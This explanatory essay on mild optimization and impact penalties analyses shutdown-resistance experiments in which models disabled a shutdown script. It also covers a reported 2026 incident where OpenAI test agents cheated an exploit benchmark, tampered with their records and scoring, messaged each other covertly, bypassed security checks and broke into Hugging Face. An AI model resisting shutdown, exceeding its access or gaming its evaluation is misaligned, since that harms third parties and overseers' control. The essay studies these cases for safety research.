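Bad luck therefore lowers the target, and the aspiration-based broom accepts that a leaking cauldron will sometimes end up empty. A broom that kept its target at 0.99 after the leak would choose something close to its most reliable plan, which is often its most drastic one.

The same method covers several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies, which are complete ways of behaving. They prove that the agent will meet any aspiration surrounded by these policies' expected results, and that suitable policies exist whenever the aspiration is achievable. The preparatory work grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so the method isn't limited to tiny problems. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove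 how long it takes to find the reference policies, but tests on randomly generated problems suggest that the number of attempts grows only in proportion to d.

Those tests measured computing time, not safety. The proof guarantees only that an agent with a correct model of the world hits its target on average.

### Choosing between mixtures that all hit the target

Safety therefore depends on how the agent chooses among adequate actions. Dima and colleagues remark that choosing at random is a useful precaution, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But this helps little in the cauldron example. If the broom starts with plan A and picks a counteracting plan at random from the other four, it picks D or E half the time.

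They also suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable. This would discourage the satisficer's long-odds gamble on paperclips, but it wouldn't help with an all-or-nothing goal, because the outcome of a job with a 0.99 chance of success is equally variable whichever plans produce that chance.

A better criterion for the broom is how far it departs from a default policy, such as the behaviour of people doing similar work. The standard measure is

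Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / γ(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses plan a, and γ(a) is the base probability from before. The mixture of A and B scores 0.68 and the mixture of A and E scores 5.6, so the broom has a clear reason to prefer the first. But this brings back the base distribution, with all the difficulties of finding one.

Another criterion, "disordering potential", needs no record of human behaviour. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down. When each action has only one possible result, the measure is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A broom with one bucket might have eight, which gives 2.1, and a broom in charge of the town's water might have a million, which gives 13.8. The measure therefore discourages plan E. It may discourage plan D less, because people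 are unpredictable too, and a workshop they can't enter has fewer possible futures.

Dima and colleagues advise against always choosing the action that scores best on such criteria, because that would reintroduce maximizing. They propose choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × score), so that an action is less likely the higher (worse) its score. β sets how strict the agent is. With β at 1, the broom would choose the A and B mixture 140 times as often as its other mixture. It would still seize the town's water about once in 210 jobs, more often than the quantilizer did. Doubling β reduces this to about once in 30,000 jobs, but a very large β makes the agent simply minimize the score.

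### Keeping side effects small without trying too hard

The same advice applies to the impact penalties that Yudkowsky tried on Mickey's broom. In Arbital's *Low impact*, he hopes that "few side effects" is a simpler idea than "no bad side effects" and so easier for a machine to learn.

He treats low impact and mild optimization as separate requirements, and thinks an agent needs both. An agent that only optimized mildly might find an easy plan that happened to be catastrophic. If an agent only had to keep its impact low, it would try as hard as possible to drive that impact towards zero, and would have the same trouble stopping as Mickey's broom. After filling the cauldron, it might mop up the drips, smooth out its footprints, and then alter Mickey's memory of having seen a broom walk.

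In some of Yudkowsky's more alarming examples, the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing. The agent then has a reason to edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected course. Yudkowsky also recalls a proposed penalty that somebody wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on making extremely unlikely disasters slightly less likely.

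A flaw in the impact measure would do less harm if the agent were milder. In the cauldron example, suppose the designers subtract a penalty for impact from each plan's score, which is enough to rank D and E below plan A. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then draws only from C and B, and never carries out a harmful plan. If a flaw in the measure hides the harm in plan D, that plan returns to the top of the ranking, but the quantilizer still chooses it only one time in 100, while a maximizer with the same flawed measure would choose it every time.

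The combination helps less when an ordinary human action can exploit the flaw. Arbital describes two machines with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can reason that if it did nothing, the other would do nearly the same work, so it counts its own impact as almost zero, however much the pair changes. An agent could therefore avoid its penalty by building its own backup. Engineers install backups all the time, so building one would not be unusual for a quantilizer that imitated them.

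## Language-model agents given small tasks: experiments and the Hugging Face break-in

Mickey's broom and Russell's coffee robot maximize by definition, because the people who made up these examples gave them utility functions. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so developers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim for. A model that rechecks easy sums may only have picked up a habit. Agents that can run commands on a computer provide a better test, because they can interfere with other things to protect their task.

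### Simple sums and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, built an experiment that closely resembles the coffee errand. A model had to solve a list of easy maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model read a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. It could run the command anyway and leave the list unfinished, or disable the script and carry on.

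In Palisade's first trials in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a later version of the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

The coffee argument predicts this. In the toy problem, the robot resists when p, the chance of an interruption, is greater than r + k, where r is the risk that resisting will backfire and k is any penalty for resisting. The notice presented the shutdown as certain, so p was 1. Disabling a script is easy for these models, so r was small, and the basic instructions gave them no reason to hold back. Thorstad also finds the result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would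 do anything except interrupt it.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when Palisade gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

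These instructions work like the penalty k. Because p was 1, a model that weighed the options would comply only if it counted interference as worse than losing the rest of the task. One plain sentence was enough to make GPT-5 comply, while Grok 4 needed the strongest wording. But Grok 4 resisted in some runs and not others under the same instruction, whereas a maximizer with fixed values would resist every time or never. Language models generate text partly at random, so Grok 4 may have interpreted the instruction differently from run to run. It may also have had no settled ranking of the two options.

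### Were the instructions unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a simpler explanation, that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and it was unclear which mattered more. To test this, they built a similar experiment in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would waste its work. They ran each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

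| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| They ask the model to allow one | 84% |
| They put the shutdown above the maths and explain how to comply | 100% |
| They add that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The notice comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to submit the answers early. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs (top row), but it didn't sabotage the shutdown in all the others. It sometimes issued no command at all, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, which is why the clearer instructions explained what to do.

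Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it was confused. In a third of the runs in which it didn't comply under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. When the instructions asked it to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply much less often, and 89 per cent of those failures included this reasoning. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which resisted in 500 runs.

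This is good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it expected a newer model to replace it, and none of the three did. The coffee argument doesn't need a survival drive, because the robot resists only to protect its errand. All three models accepted a shutdown once they had submitted their answers, as the bottom row of the table shows. That fits the coffee argument and also LeCun's point about a robot that has delivered its coffee. The sums were easy, so the models had little reason to doubt their answers or ask for more time to check them.

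"Unclear instructions" and "protecting the task" are therefore compatible explanations. A model that interprets its instructions as putting the maths first will treat the shutdown as an obstacle, and clearer instructions change that interpretation. It is unclear whether designers can rely on such instructions. The DeepMind researchers don't claim that theirs would work in other settings, and an instruction about one shutdown script doesn't cover other ways of resisting, like the moat of piranhas in Russell's reply to Vardi.

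In further experiments that Palisade published in October 2025, most models complied, but Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown under clarified instructions, TRT World (2025) reported. Palisade said that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may have taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, but it said this needed further work.

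Live Science reports that Grok 4's rate of resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the strictest wording of the instruction to allow it, but Thorstad gives 2 per cent for the same wording. The position of the instruction may account for the difference. In Palisade's first experiments, models resisted more often when the instruction was in the developer's message than when it was in the user's. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's message priority, so they should resist less often when the instruction is there. A model that carefully weighed its instructions would be unlikely to do the opposite.

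Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude much about catastrophic risks from the study. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4, and the DeepMind team's wording eliminated resistance in the models the team tested. These limits are fair, but they don't change the narrower finding that several models, without being told to, disabled a shutdown script so they could finish some easy sums.

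A one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, concluded that apparent failures of this kind can have surprisingly mundane causes. Its author thought the most interesting open question was whether models would resist shutdown again, despite the DeepMind fix, if experimenters pressed them harder to finish or made the shutdown look like a system fault. All the models tested above date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much more capable agents of 2026.

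### Holding a quantity at a target

A shutdown test can't show whether a model will stop when it has done enough, because the shutdown comes before the work is complete. BioBlue, a 2025 benchmark by Roland Pihlakas and a co-author, tests this more directly. The model has to keep a quantity at a target, as a thermostat does with temperature, and the benchmark checks whether the model drifts into maximizing the quantity instead.

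Such a drift would differ from the flood in Mickey's workshop, which could happen only because the broom's task set no upper limit on the water in the cauldron. Suppose a model controls a tank and succeeds if the water is between 45 and 55 litres at noon. A model that maximizes its chance of success would aim for about 50 litres, then check the gauge again and again, and perhaps buy a second gauge. It would not pour in 500 litres, because that would guarantee failure. A model that keeps pouring past 55 litres is either no longer pursuing the target or has fallen back on a habit of treating more as better.

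Both faults waste water, but they need different remedies. Mild optimization would help with the broom but not with a model that has forgotten its target. That model would need a reminder of the target, or training on more tasks where too much is as bad as too little.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a similar failure in models that are given one goal at the start, such as making money, and a different one later, such as investing in environmentally friendly companies. The model may follow the new instruction only in part. A maximizer would switch completely if it had adopted the new goal, or only as far as switching helped it make money if it had kept the old one. A partial switch therefore looks more like persistence with the old goal than a calculation of how to maximize either one.

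### The Hugging Face break-in

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and return a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. The exercises are hard, but success is all-or-nothing and requires only one flag.

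OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

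The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

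The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those given exercises that couldn't be solved. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Within hours of setting up the message board, these agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without breaking into anything.

An agent could then have submitted its flag and received full marks. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents spent days looking for ways around the supposed check, including altering the records of their own actions, replacing the software they were supposed to attack, and interfering with the scoring.

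As in the cauldron example, the agents already had what they needed and kept working because they doubted that it would count. But many of these agents thought they would probably fail, whereas Mickey's broom starts out 99.9 per cent sure of success. If an agent thought the check was 90 per cent likely, submitting the flag would have had at most a 10 per cent chance of success. A reliable way to deceive the scorer might have raised that to nearly 100 per cent, a gain in probability of about 0.9, compared with the 0.00009 that Mickey's broom gains by seizing the town's water.

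The incident shows that a false belief about how a task will be scored can make a drastic plan look worthwhile, even after the agent has found an easy one that works. It does not show agents going to extremes for a slightly higher chance of success, because an agent that was cheating only to get a good score would have had the same reason to learn how the scorer worked.

### What the attackers were looking for

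METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. Many of them were already confident that their exercise was impossible, and an impossible exercise would have no legitimate answer to steal. Early reports gave a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) writing in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI had already said that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

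METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 cited learning about the scorer or gaining access to it as a reason for joining, and 89 also cited finding a solution or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Fortune's account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the motives and had no time to check the results carefully. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

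Most agents quickly joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent took part. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One agent that became a leading coordinator wrote that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left.

A maximizer with resources to spare could reason like this too, but it would also consider what could go wrong. Breaking into another company is likely to attract attention, and then Hugging Face could lock the agents out or OpenAI could end the test. METR found that the agents often planned how to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. Unless the searches of the transcripts missed such reasoning, the agents mostly ignored one of the largest risks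 to their own success. They seem to have been persistent without planning far ahead.

The agents understood their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions stated that only the specified weakness would count, and METR found that agents often acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of scope. One explained its decision with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulation. Agents considered alerting a person in only three to six transcripts, and none of those agents did so.

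### One agent that stopped and others that gave up their runs

In some of the reasoning METR found, agents do compare probabilities. One agent had prepared an extra trick for submitting its flag. Just before submitting, it estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining the submission, so it removed the trick.

This is the calculation from the toy problem, with p below 0.05 and r above 0.2. The agent rejected a safeguard because it might backfire and because it considered the evidence for its flag strong enough. It was still cheating, and its estimates were rough guesses, but it didn't add precautions merely because it could.

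Other agents gave up their own chances of success for experiments that required them to disable the software they had to break into, or to end their runs early so that the others could see how the scorer behaved. Organizers looked for volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed. It believed that it had disqualified itself by seeing a flag it had not earned, and reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

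An agent that maximized its own probability of success would not do this if it had any chance left. Suppose it still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would use up that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The agent would lose 0.05 expected passes, while the others would gain 0.3 between them. One reluctant volunteer wrote of the "expected aggregate" in much this way. It appears to have been weighing probabilities on behalf of the group, although nobody had given it the group's success as a goal.

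It may also simply have learned to cooperate. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes required collaboration, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR saw little bargaining and no obvious free-riding, though agents with their own goals would have had good reasons for both. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang uses the term "peer-preservation" for other findings, in which models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. This only loosely resembles the behavior of the ExploitGym agents, which were helping their peers to pass a test.

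An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted, since a model may write down a calculation that had little influence on what it did. The agent that removed its trick provides better evidence than most, because its action matched its estimate.

### What training may have rewarded

OpenAI described the model behind most of the attack as highly persistent. METR did not investigate how training produced the model's behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope. The behaviour began before the July test. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' unexpected communication to May, and METR notes that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training that month. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and in early July their heavy use of it caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*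 (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

Training on impossible exercises could make a model persistent. Suppose 35 of every 100 practice exercises are impossible, and the model earns 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. A model that doesn't cheat can pass at most 65. Any reward it earns on the other 35 must come from cheating, so those exercises can teach it only to cheat or to keep trying until it finds a way to. Giving up always earns 0. If the reward also doesn't depend on effort, as is often the case for reasoning models, a thousand further attempts don't reduce it. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that its training included many impossible exercises, so this is only a possible explanation.

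It matches Palisade's guess about the shutdown experiments. In both cases, a model may have learned that reward comes from finishing the task, and that notices, rules and missing permissions are obstacles like any others. Such a model could disable a shutdown script without estimating any probabilities.

The evidence on Hugging Face supports a mixture of explicit reasoning and trained habit. The agents' work on the scorer was a safeguard in the sense used here, because they wanted to raise the chance that their flag would count and compared ways to do it. Their speed in joining the attack, their vague hopes for it and their neglect of the people who might stop them fit a trained habit better. A habit of persistence can keep an agent going while it reasons explicitly about how to proceed. An agent can behave this way without maximizing a utility function in everything it does.

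### How to tell the difference

An agent that weighs probabilities and an agent trained to persist can behave identically when persistence makes success more likely. To tell them apart, experimenters have to create situations in which persistence doesn't help.

| Change to the experiment | Agent that weighs its own chance of success | Agent trained to persist |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a shutdown falls from certainty to 1 in 50, and disabling the script has a 1 in 10 chance of ruining the work | Leaves the script alone | Disables it about as often as before |
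| The agent gets convincing proof that the scorer looks only at the flag | Submits the flag | May keep looking for tricks |
| The task becomes impossible even by cheating, and the agent knows it | Has no reason to continue | Keeps trying |
| A new kind of safeguard works better than any it met in training | Uses it once it understands the benefit | Tends to repeat familiar methods |

Varying the chance of a shutdown would be the most informative change, and experimenters could do it by altering a few words in Palisade's notice. The shutdown was always certain in the experiments described above, so they show that models respond to a threat but not whether the response depends on how likely the shutdown is. If the risk of ruining the work stayed at 10 per cent, an agent that weighed probabilities and had no other reason to hold back would begin to resist when the chance of a shutdown passed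 10 per cent. If a model resisted equally often whatever the chance of a shutdown, that would suggest a habit.

A single run couldn't settle this, because an agent may misjudge the odds or suspect a trick. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a puzzle, and an agent that suspected this would also have little reason to believe the stated probability. The experimenters would need to ask the agent for its own estimates, repeat the test with many tasks, and check whether its choices followed those estimates.

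The results so far are mixed. The models in the DeepMind experiment stopped resisting when there was nothing left to protect, as a weigher would. The ExploitGym agents devised new methods together, including a way to prove who had sent a message, so they were doing more than repeating a familiar routine. But they also pursued the attack when they couldn't say what they expected to find.

Further training may blur the distinction between a model that always persists and one that maximizes its probability of success. A model that always persists will sometimes ruin a good answer by trying another trick. If developers reward only success, across enough tasks with different odds, the model should learn to persist when that helps and to stop when it hurts. It would then behave more and more like a maximizer, even though nobody wrote down that goal.

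Developers could look for a rewarded habit by comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training, or by training two copies that differ only in whether the practice exercises include impossible ones. If only the copy given impossible exercises attacked outside systems, that would be strong evidence that training had rewarded the habit. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and barred its own researchers from using it. METR was unable to query the model.
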